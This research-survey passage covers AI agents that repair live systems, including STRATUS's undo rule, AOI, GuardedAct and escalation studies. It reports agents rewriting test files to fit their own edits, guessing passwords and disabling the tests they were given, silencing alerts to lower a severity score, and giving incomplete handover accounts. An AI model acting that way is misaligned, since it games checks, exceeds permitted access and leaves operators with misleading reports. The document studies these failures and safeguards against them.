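Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, isolated time pressure more directly by giving models the same games twice, once with the clock paused while they thought and once with it running. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, the model that can only choose from a list of options, in five of six types of game when the clock was paused. When the clock kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev took about half a second.

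The size of this effect won't carry over to repairs, because a game character can die in half a second while most outages last for minutes, but the method would. SRE-Marathon could keep the same sixty faults and change only how long each one lasts, then hold the duration constant and change only how many faults are active at once.

### Mistakes carried from one task to the next

An agent's performance could also decline over a long session, even if it faces only one problem at a time. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Reset* by giving agents the same tasks in separate sessions and in one continuous session of up to 40 tasks. The tasks were office chores and software repairs, not outages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well either way, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average in the continuous session.

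But all three models worked differently in the long session. They wrote 20% to 60% less than in separate sessions, and in the software tasks they inspected 24% to 32% fewer files. This saved effort when they remembered the code correctly. But DeepSeek v4 Pro also changed existing test files about ten times as often, to make the tests fit its own broad edits.

The agents also reused their own scripts, including any mistakes in them. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 without checking for more, then reused it in later tasks. Across the three models, runs with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, since Froger and colleagues didn't assign the scripts at random.

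An SRE agent could do the same with a log search that is too narrow, like the one Claude ran while monitoring a release. If the agent saves the search as a script, the script could mislead it in every later incident.

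## STRATUS and the rule that a failed repair must be undone

An agent that retries a repair on a live system usually starts from whatever state its last attempt left. STRATUS, an SRE agent from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, first returns the system to its state before that attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *STRATUS* that, under three assumptions, this prevents the agent from leaving a system worse than it found it. STRATUS repaired nine of 13 failures with undo and three without it in one set of tests, but undo made no difference in another set.

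### Four agents and one writer

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection agent notices a failure, the diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause, the mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses a repair that fails. All four use off-the-shelf models, but ordinary code controls which agent runs next.

STRATUS's detection and diagnosis agents can only read the system. Its mitigation and undo agents can change it, but a lock prevents them from doing so at the same time. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer or an autoscaler can still change the system during a repair.

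A filter also checks each command before it runs. It blocks some destructive commands, such as one that deletes a whole group of services, and commands that wait for typed input. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5% of the agent's commands would have hung without this filter.

### Transactional No-Regression

Chen and colleagues call their rule Transactional No-Regression. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or all get reversed. To decide between the two, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad the system's state *s* is:

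μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

|*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability) and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive and set how much each kind of problem counts. With invented weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with five alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. A complete crash has infinite severity.

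The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. Only one agent can change the system at a time.
2. Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
3. A transaction contains at most a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

Each repair then follows three steps:

1. **Checkpoint:** the mitigation agent records the current state, *s*_pre.
2. **Execute:** it runs its commands in order, which leaves the system in a new state, *s*_post.
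3. **Commit or abort:** if the system has not crashed and μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre), the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

The paper includes these examples:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity that other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine, then add copies of the service | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 12 → 9 |
| Stop a service, update it, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 15 → 11 |
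| Do the same with a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 → 15 |

In the first example, severity rises to 18 while the work is moving, then falls to 9. An agent that stopped when severity first rose would have abandoned a good repair. The second and third repairs have similar severity halfway through, at 22 and 24, and only their final states distinguish them. STRATUS therefore waits until the end of the transaction to decide whether to undo a repair.

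The visible states are those that exist between transactions. Let *b* be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. The claim is that no visible state has a severity above *b*, and the proof is by induction on those states.

The first visible state has severity *b*, so the claim holds at the start. Now suppose it holds for some visible state *s*ᵢ. There are three possibilities for the next one:

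- An agent only reads. The state stays the same, so its severity is still at most *b*.
- A transaction commits. The rule requires μ(*s*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ μ(*s*ᵢ), and μ(*s*ᵢ) ≤ *b*, so μ(*s*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *b*.
- A transaction aborts. Undo restores *s*ᵢ exactly, so the severity is again at most *b*.

The claim therefore holds for every visible state. The same argument shows that severity never rises from one visible state to the next.

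The limit of 20 commands has a weaker basis. Chen and colleagues ran their agents with limits of 3 to 30 steps per problem. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems when limited to three steps and about 54% when limited to ten, and the agents' results levelled off after 15 steps. The limit therefore reflects how many steps agents need to succeed, and is little guide to how much damage they can do within it. At PocketOS, for example, one request deleted the production data.

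### How STRATUS reverses a change

Whenever the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack, a list it reads from newest to oldest. The entry contains the action and the earlier state of whatever the agent changed.

Suppose the agent changes a service's settings twice and then deletes one running copy. The undo agent recreates the copy, restores the settings from before the second change, and then restores those from before the first. If it restored the two sets of settings in the opposite order, the first change would remain.

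Kubernetes is well suited to undoing changes because engineers declare the state they want and the software works towards it. STRATUS can often undo a change by restoring the old declaration, which Kubernetes then applies. STRATUS restores only the objects that the agent changed, so in the ticket shop it could reverse a bad server setting without erasing the tickets sold since the checkpoint.

STRATUS is supposed to reject any action that can't be undone, or replace it with one that can. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

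### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks with simulated failures in live systems. With GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent, and 50.0% of the ITBench problems, compared with 9.2%. It was much slower than the other agents because it could retry up to nine times.

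They then removed parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered.

| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab problems solved | Average time | ITBench problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | 9 of 18 | 28.7 minutes |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | 9 of 18 | 28.5 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | 2 of 18 | 4.5 minutes |

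In AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved only one more problem with retries but no undo than with a single attempt. Adding undo let it solve another six. This is unusually direct evidence that errors compound, because both versions could retry, but the version without undo had to work on a system that its own failed repairs had altered.

The sample is small, though, and the scores depend on how random the model's output is. At settings that made it more random, the full version of STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the AIOpsLab problems. Those scores are still above the 23% for retrying without undo, but Chen and colleagues don't report how the version without undo did at the same settings. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might undo its failed repairs without a separate undo agent.

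In ITBench, undo did not change the number of problems solved. STRATUS passed eight of the 18 problems by restarting the failing services one by one, and solved only one of the other ten. The program that created the faults did not recognise the restarted copies, so the faults disappeared. ITBench also scored repairs mainly by whether the alerts had cleared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

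The agent's mistakes on those eight problems were also easy to correct. About 44% of its state-changing commands were errors, such as choosing a nonexistent software version, that it noticed and replaced on the next attempt. Undo adds little when the next attempt can overwrite a failed repair, but it matters more when the failed repair blocks the right one.

### A failed repair that blocked the next one

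Chen and colleagues describe one such AIOpsLab run. A hotel booking application had lost its storage classes, the records that define how Kubernetes creates disks. Six databases could not start without them.

In its first attempt, STRATUS created one of the missing storage classes but specified Amazon's disk service, which the test system did not use, so the databases still had no disks. Kubernetes does not allow the disk service in an existing storage class to be changed, so editing the class would have failed. STRATUS deleted it and created all six classes with the local disk service, which fixed the problem.

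The undo did not correct the agent's diagnosis. During the first attempt, the agent had also blamed a connection problem with Consul, the application's directory of services. Because this theory was still in its notes during the second attempt, the agent restarted Consul before looking at the list of storage classes. The restart was unnecessary but did no lasting harm.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a later system that restores both the environment and the agent's context but keeps a memory of previous attempts. The memory is safest if it records what happened and leaves out the agent's explanation. A note such as "Created the class, and the disks are still missing" is useful in the next attempt even if the agent's explanation was wrong.

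The timing of the check also matters. When the second attempt in this run ended, several services were still failing. STRATUS waited five minutes before its final check, and by then requests were succeeding. If it had checked immediately, it could have undone a correct repair.

### When severity stays the same

The formal rule keeps a repair that leaves severity unchanged, but STRATUS appears to have been stricter in the printed run. After each attempt, it checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the components are healthy, and it undoes the attempt if any check fails.

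The difference matters for the wrong storage class, which probably did not raise severity. All 117 test requests had failed earlier in the attempt, and the log records 63 failures at the end in one place and 117 in another. Under the formal rule, STRATUS would therefore probably have kept the storage class, which would then have blocked the correct repair.

But the stricter rule causes the opposite mistake when a system has two faults. If the ticket shop has both a connection leak and an expired certificate, repairing either one alone leaves sales at zero, so the rule would undo a correct repair.

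| A change with no visible benefit | Formal rule | Rule in the printed run |
|---|---|---|
| Useless, and blocks a later repair | Keeps it, wrongly | Undoes it, rightly |
| One of two repairs that the system needs | Keeps it, rightly | Undoes it, wrongly |

Neither rule is right in both cases, because an agent can't distinguish them by severity alone. It often can by checking a specific prediction, such as the one about the number of open connections in the ticket shop. In the storage class example, the agent would predict that a database gets its disk, and it should undo the change if the disk never appears.

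Useless changes can also accumulate under the formal rule. Ten attempts of 20 commands each could leave up to 200 changes in the system without reducing severity.

### Harm inside a transaction

The proof covers only the states between transactions, but users also experience the states within them. In the 15 → 24 → 30 example, the other agents see a constant 15 while users experience 30. The rule doesn't limit how far the value can rise within a transaction, so even a complete crash satisfies the guarantee if the undo agent can reverse it.

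The hidden harm grows with the number of attempts. Suppose five attempts fail, and each one raises severity from 15 to an average of 24 for three minutes. The extra harm is 5 × 3 × (24 − 15) = 135 severity-minutes, but the visible record shows 15 throughout. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab repair problems. A count of degraded requests, like the one in SRE-Marathon, would include this harm.

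Undoing a failed repair can't restore the lost time either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats time as unrecoverable in its theory of which agent actions are reversible. For a service that loses $10,000 a minute, a failed three-minute repair costs $30,000 even if the undo is perfect.

### A system that changes on its own

The proof assumes that the system doesn't change while an agent is only reading from it. On a live service, traffic can grow or the fault can spread during that time, so severity can exceed *b* even if STRATUS changes nothing.

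Such changes can also lead STRATUS to the wrong decision:

| Severity at the checkpoint | Severity later with no repair | Severity later with the repair | Decision | Was the repair helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 18 | Undo | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | 13 | Keep | No |

In the first row, the failure is getting worse and the repair slows it down, but STRATUS undoes the repair because 18 is more than 15. In the second row, the failure is ending by itself and the repair delays the recovery, but STRATUS keeps it. STRATUS should compare each result with the no-action baseline, but nobody can observe that directly during a real incident. If the agent repairs only one of several similar servers, the others provide a rough substitute.

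A related problem is that a change may pass the check and cause a failure an hour later. By then STRATUS may have begun another transaction, whose checkpoint already contains the harmful change, so undoing that transaction would not remove it. Waiting longer before committing would catch some of these cases, but not a defect like the one in Microsoft's July update, which stayed hidden for more than three months.

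### Changes that undo cannot reverse

The second assumption, that undo is exact, is the hardest to meet. A talk by NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, gives the example of stopping a virtual machine and starting it again. The machine may come back with a different network address, and other programs may still use the old one. NICTA suggests listing the properties that must be restored, then checking before the operation whether undo can restore them. Some differences, such as a new creation date, may not matter.

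Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. If each undo works 90% of the time, as in the better of two results from an earlier test of backend repairs, the chance that five in a row all work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly for data inside applications and effects outside the system, and that their filter may miss some destructive actions. Their experiments measure how often repairs succeed, but not how often undo restores the earlier state exactly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that researchers often build rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover.

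Effects outside the system are especially hard to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in the middle of a task, gives the example of an agent that charges a customer and gets an error. The charge may have gone through anyway, so retrying can bill the customer twice. In the ticket shop, restoring an old database record would not return the money or withdraw the confirmation email. The shop could only compensate for the mistake by issuing a refund and sending another message.

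A team can prepare for this by sorting actions in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes three classes, based on whether the agent can compensate for an action fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last class need explicit permission. *POLAR* (2026) objects that STRATUS builds its undo path from a record of what the agent has already done, so nobody can review that path until the agent has acted. An undo plan written beforehand would let a reviewer notice a missing step while the system is still intact.

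### Lowering severity without repairing anything

An agent can also lower severity by silencing alerts. In the invented example, five alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine gave a severity of 12. If the agent turns off four alerts, the severity becomes 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. STRATUS would commit this change, which scores better than the genuine repair in the 12 → 18 → 9 example but does nothing for users.

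The separate checks on requests and components make this easier to detect, because customers' requests would still fail. They give less protection against restarts. In ITBench a restart did remove the artificial fault, but in the ticket shop it would only close the leaked connections, and every check would pass until the connections ran out again 40 minutes later.

A team can reduce the problem by denying the agent permission to change alerts and giving failed requests a high weight. The team can also repeat the check once the fault has had time to return, or recreate the conditions that triggered it, as the *Incident-Arena* graders did.

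### AOI and the separation of reasoning from action

AOI, a system from March 2026, puts more emphasis on preventing wrong changes. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that STRATUS ties reasoning too closely to action. They report that early repair attempts by STRATUS damaged the state of the system it was repairing and caused further failures, but they don't say how often this happened.

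AOI also has four agents, with different permissions:

| Agent | Task | Access to the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Forms theories and decides what to do next | None |
| Probe | Investigates | Read-only |
| Executor | Carries out repairs | Can make changes that match an approved list |
| Compressor | Summarises the output of commands | None |

The Observer can request evidence from the Probe, request a change from the Executor, or mark the task as finished. Before acting, the Executor can have the Probe check the system again. If a command fails, the Executor analyses the error and writes a corrected command, much as STRATUS's mitigation agent does within a transaction.

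In AOI's version of the storage class problem, the Observer had the Probe list the failing services and inspect the disk requests before anything was changed. The Executor then created the missing class correctly on its first attempt, deleted the stuck disk requests and restarted the services. The Probe confirmed that all 12 components were running. The repair took 19 minutes. STRATUS took about 14 minutes on its version, including the failed attempt, but the two runs used different set-ups.

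Reading first did not make every step reversible. The disk requests that AOI deleted had no disks attached, so deleting them lost no data. If they had been attached to working disks, deleting them could have destroyed the databases, depending on the storage settings.

On the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, AOI solved seven with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, while STRATUS solved three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten with the benchmark's simple reference agent, which has neither STRATUS's undo nor AOI's separation of roles, so a stronger model helped more than either design on this test. But the score doesn't measure whether the simple agent left the other three systems worse than it found them, which is the harm that undo is meant to limit.

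Yang and colleagues also ran AOI five times with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. It repaired three of the 13 systems in every run and six in at least one run. Damage from one run does not carry over to the next, so separate runs resemble retries with a perfect undo. Here they doubled the number of systems repaired. STRATUS with the same model repaired the same two systems in all five runs, although it could undo and retry within each run.

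Separating the roles means the Observer can miss evidence, because it sees only the Compressor's summaries. If a summary omits the one line that names the missing storage class, the Observer can't find it in the raw output. Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily produce better repairs. When Yang and colleagues trained the Observer, its detection rate on new problems rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but the repair rate stayed at 14.3% because the Executor still wrote the commands.

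## GuardedAct and the decision whether to act at all

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* proposed GuardedAct in September 2026 to stop wrong commands before they reach the live system. GuardedAct tries each repair on a simulated copy of the system, then either runs it on the live system or sends it to a person. It has no option to leave the system alone. A July 2026 model by Dai and colleagues includes that option and also lets the agent wait for more evidence.

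### How GuardedAct scores a repair

GuardedAct receives a diagnosis from another program, a map of which services depend on which, and recent performance figures. A language model then proposes repairs from five allowed types: restart a service, drain it (stop sending it new work), shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its requests, or roll back a configuration.

The simulated copy consists of stand-ins for the real services that replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies each candidate to the copy and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than 5 percentage points above normal, or while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before. The blast radius of repair *a* is

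*B*(*a*) = sum over services *s* of *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

Here *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the simulated minute that it spends degraded. The sum covers services up to three links away from the one under repair. GuardedAct then calculates its confidence that someone could safely reverse the repair:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

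*B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the incident, and *r*(*a*) is a fixed reversibility score for that type of repair. GuardedAct runs the repair if *RC*(*a*) is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

A restart has a reversibility of 0.10, so it passes only if (*B* / *B*max) × 0.9 is at most 0.4. Its blast radius can therefore be at most 44% of the largest among the candidates. The same calculation gives a limit for each type:

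| Repair | Reversibility | Largest blast radius that passes, as a share of *B*max |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | No limit |

A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so it passes even if the simulation shows every service failing. This is risky because even an easily reversed repair can do harm before anyone reverses it, as Knight Capital's removal of its new code did.

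The score also depends on which other repairs the model suggests. Suppose a restart would degrade a checkout service (traffic weight 0.8) for half of the simulated minute and an email service (traffic weight 0.2) for all of it. The restart's blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

| Largest blast radius among the candidates | Score of the restart | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.64 | Run it |
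| 1.2 | 0.55 | Send it to a person |
| 0.6 (the restart is the only candidate) | 0.10 | Send it to a person |

The restart is equally dangerous in all three cases, but it passes only when the model has also suggested something much worse. If the model suggests only one repair and that repair has any blast radius, it is always the worst on the list, so GuardedAct would send even a nearly harmless restart to a person. A fixed limit avoids this problem, and Microsoft's Azure networking team uses one, according to *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026). GuardedAct also labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the formula doesn't use the label.

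### Results of the 500 trials

The test used a demonstration social network on Kubernetes, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that were degraded after the repair. A trial counted as a recovery if the system was healthy again within five minutes.

| Method | Recovery | Collateral damage | Average recovery time | Actions sent to people |
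|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, direct execution | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Language model limited to the five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| Full GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounted for more than half of the reduction in collateral damage, and is much simpler than building a simulated copy. The simulation and the gate together reduced collateral damage by another 9 percentage points and added about eight seconds per action.

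The paper doesn't explain how the trials handled the 35% of actions that went to people. If each trial had one action and none of the escalated ones led to recovery, the recovery rate could not exceed 65%. Either someone resolved many of the escalated cases or GuardedAct ran a safer candidate instead. The average recovery time would also give a real engineer little time to read and answer a request.

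The results for the gate are hard to reconcile. Removing it reportedly lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, because dangerous repairs went ahead and caused further failures. But lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65% to 94%, while the share of actions sent to people fell from 80% to 5%. The gate stops so few actions at 0.3 that removing it should change little. If each trial had one action, letting the last 5% through could lower recovery only to 89%, well above the 67% to 73% that the reported drop implies. Trials with several actions each might explain part of the difference.

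The version without the gate also did worse than the version with neither gate nor simulation, which recovered 78%. The trials are therefore poor evidence of what the gate contributes, though they reasonably support the claim that the whole package reduces collateral damage. Loosening the threshold raised the "harm rate", which the paper does not define, from below 2% to 12%.

### Leaving a fault alone

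Sometimes the safest choice is to do nothing. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, which ranks possible responses to a network fault, including "Do not apply any mitigation", by their estimated effect on customers' connections.

In one simulated example, a link loses roughly one packet in 100,000. Disabling it, as the cloud provider's guide instructs, congests other links and leaves the slowest 1% of connections with at most 3.6 megabits per second. If the operator leaves the link alone, that limit is 14.2 megabits per second.

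Then someone cuts another cable. If the operator has already disabled the lossy link and now does nothing, the figure falls to 2.7. Turning the lossy link back on raises it to 14.2 again. Doing nothing was right for the first fault but wrong for the second, so a rule of always acting or never acting would have failed. SWARM effectively estimates what will happen if no one acts, before anyone does, which is possible because engineers can model network traffic fairly well. Making that estimate would be harder for a fault in an application's code.

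### Remediation as a constrained decision

Dai and colleagues' agent chooses among repairs, escalating to a person, waiting for more evidence, and doing nothing. It earns a reward *r* of 1 for resolving the incident and 0 for a partial repair or an escalation. A failed or harmful repair earns a penalty of −κ, where κ is a positive number. The cost *c* is 1 for a false remediation, meaning a repair that fails or worsens the incident, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

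maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ ε

E is the average over incidents, *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action. The factor γ gives later steps less weight. The operator sets the budget ε, which was 0.10 in the main test.

The penalty alone makes the agent cautious. Suppose the penalty κ is 3 and a repair either works, with probability *p*, or fails. Its expected reward is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. Below that, escalating is better because its reward is zero. The budget limits false repairs even when the expected reward is positive.

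At each decision, the agent estimates three risks for each repair: its blast radius, the chance that a rollback would fail, and the uncertainty of the prediction. It measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit for even one of these risks. GuardedAct instead multiplies blast radius by difficulty of reversal, so an easily reversed repair can pass no matter how far its effects spread.

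In one case, a network fault cut off a payment service. The restart in the runbook risked corrupting payments in progress and disrupting six other services. The agent rejected it because its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. Draining connections scored 0.12, passed all three limits and resolved the incident in 52 seconds. An irreversibility of 0.12 implies a reversibility of 0.88, whereas GuardedAct gives its own drain action a reversibility of 0.20. The two actions may differ in detail, but a team should measure such scores on its own system before relying on them.

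### What the test measured

The researchers tested the model on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. They introduced 11 types of fault and recorded 8,320 decisions, trying each action on an isolated copy. The agent learned from "historical" decisions made by a simulated operator that chose at random a quarter of the time.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Escalated |
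|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Full model | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Full model without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

The model produced 39% fewer false remediations than the runbook, but it also escalated 36.5% of its decisions. If the published rate follows the formula and counts false remediations as a share of all decisions, escalating a random 36.5% of the runbook's decisions would have lowered its rate from 18.3% to 11.6%, almost as low as the model's. If the rate covers only repairs that the agent carried out, the model did choose safer ones. When escalation rates were matched at about 34%, the model had 11.4% false remediations and four alternatives had 13.8% to 14.8%, which suggests some skill in choosing. That comparison did not include the runbook.

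The agent also overspent its budget, which is supposed to be a hard limit.

| Budget for false remediation | Measured rate | Escalated | Incidents resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 76.8% |

A stricter budget raised the success rate in Dai and colleagues' test, whereas a stricter threshold lowered it in GuardedAct's trials. This is probably because Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved even if a person fixed it after an escalation. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that a system can look better by passing unresolved work to people. They recommend reporting how often the system abstains and how often people intervene. Dai and colleagues report escalations, but not how often the agent waited or did nothing, so their test provides little evidence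 about the value of either option.

GuardedAct also lets the agent escalate less when on-call engineers are busy, which saves their attention for the hardest cases. At a load of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a fixed threshold. But engineers are busiest during large outages, when a wrong repair may do the most damage, and the paper gives no false remediation rate for those periods.

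### When to gather evidence first

*Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) studies the choice to wait for evidence in a simulated chemical plant. A group of sensor readings has frozen because either a network link or the module that digitises the readings has failed. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module takes about an hour, while the plant drifts towards a shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which one failed.

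If only time mattered, an operator who planned to repair the link first should trace it whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 2/40, or 5%. In the simulations, gathering evidence was the best choice less often than this suggests. It was best in 15.5% of decisions where both causes were possible, and in 33.1% of the more dangerous ones without a backup channel. One probable reason is that other actions also reveal the cause. For example, switching to a backup channel keeps the plant supplied with readings and shows which part has failed.

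Ruzbahani also scored decisions in simulations where the true cause was fixed in advance. In these, gathering evidence scored best in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions, because the right repair was nearly always among the options and a check could only delay it. A benchmark that scores actions this way counts a sensible check as wasted time, and an agent trained on such individual scores gets a noisy signal about when to check before acting.

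### Handing over to a person

Agents often gather enough evidence to know they should stop, then continue anyway. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then blocked them, for example by making the source folder read-only. When a task needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten of 80 permitted steps. About a third of the runs still used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

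Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a person, and instructions on when to use it, cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. The agents were working on coding tasks, but the result suggests that an SRE agent also needs an explicit action for escalating, as in Dai and colleagues' model.

Agents can also hand over too little information. In 35.7% of the agents' tickets, the account of what the agent had done and verified was incomplete. The engineer who takes over an incident needs that account most of all, because any unverified fix may now be part of the problem.

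### Errors that each kind of check misses

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed command. It therefore proposes letting agents act first, provided that someone can undo the action or that permissions limit the damage. This works if an agent gets a setting wrong, but not if it deletes a database that has no backup, so that kind of action needs to be checked beforehand.

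A check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 database operations. For example, an agent might read that a copy of some data has passed validation, then publish the copy just after the validation is withdrawn. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between check and action, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without a separate check. When changes arrived at random and the check ran immediately before the write, at most 0.2% were unsafe. GuardedAct's simulation takes about eight seconds and a person's approval may take minutes, so its gap between check and action is much longer.

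The remedy is to make the condition part of the write, so that the database rejects the write if the condition no longer holds. This prevented every unsafe write that broke a listed condition. But the researchers also tried five hazards missing from the list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and it prevented none of them. GuardedAct has a similar weakness if its map of services is incomplete. It can also run a repair on the wrong service if the simulation shows no harm.

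The wording of a refusal also affects whether agents retry. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the record had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy, the agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. That rate fell to 1.6% when the researchers named the failed condition and gave its current value. The agents used small open models, so agents using stronger models may retry less.

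Checking after a repair catches a fix applied to the wrong service, because the original failure continues. But noticing the failure is not enough if the agent keeps the belief that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs on question-answering and coding tasks. In 31% of them, something had flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the error. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which a check worked.

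| Error | Check before the action | Check after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has no backup | Can prevent it | Too late |
| Repairing the wrong service | Misses it if the simulation shows no harm | Catches it if the original failure continues |
| The system changes while the agent waits for approval | Misses it unless the condition is part of the action | Catches it if the effect is visible |
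| A dependency missing from the map | Misses it | Catches it if someone monitors the affected service |
| A restart that hides a leak for 40 minutes | Misses it in a 60-second simulation | Misses it in a five-minute check |
| Rejecting a good repair | Can cause it | Can cause it by undoing the repair too soon |

Azure's networking system uses both kinds of check. Before a repair, it confirms that other equipment can carry the load and that no operation already under way would add to the damage. Afterwards, it checks the network's health, monitors it for a set period and automatically rolls back the repair if it fails. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures without human intervention, that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and that none of those repairs visibly affected customers. This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't include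 the number of incidents or a comparison with using either check alone.

Such evidence is scarce elsewhere too. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 language-model systems for operations work and found only two with authority to change a service, STRATUS and Microsoft's Nissist. Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

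## How Amazon's Kiro team limits an agent that works on live incidents

A team can also avoid harmful repairs by letting an agent investigate while a person decides what to do, as Amazon's Kiro team does. Kiro is the AI coding tool linked to the AWS outage of December 2025, and the team runs the servers that pass Kiro users' requests to AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how an agent investigates the team's alarms. Somarouthu is a developer on the team, and the agent runs on the same command-line tool that Amazon offers its customers, so this is the company's account of its own product.

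### The alarm at 2:33

At 2:33 a.m. Pacific time on a Sunday, an alarm went off because one model's answers were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm.

The agent had measured the failure, classified it and looked for evidence against other explanations. Possible explanations for a drop in availability include a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment and a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different set of logs. The agent concluded that the failure was affecting customers and that either a production bug or capacity scaling had caused it. Somarouthu reports that it had ruled out everything else.

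The agent recommended a next step but left the decision to the engineer on call, who read the report and typed one sentence to choose between "file the escalation" and "address the production bug". The choice mattered because the two remaining causes need different repairs, and adding capacity would not fix a bug.

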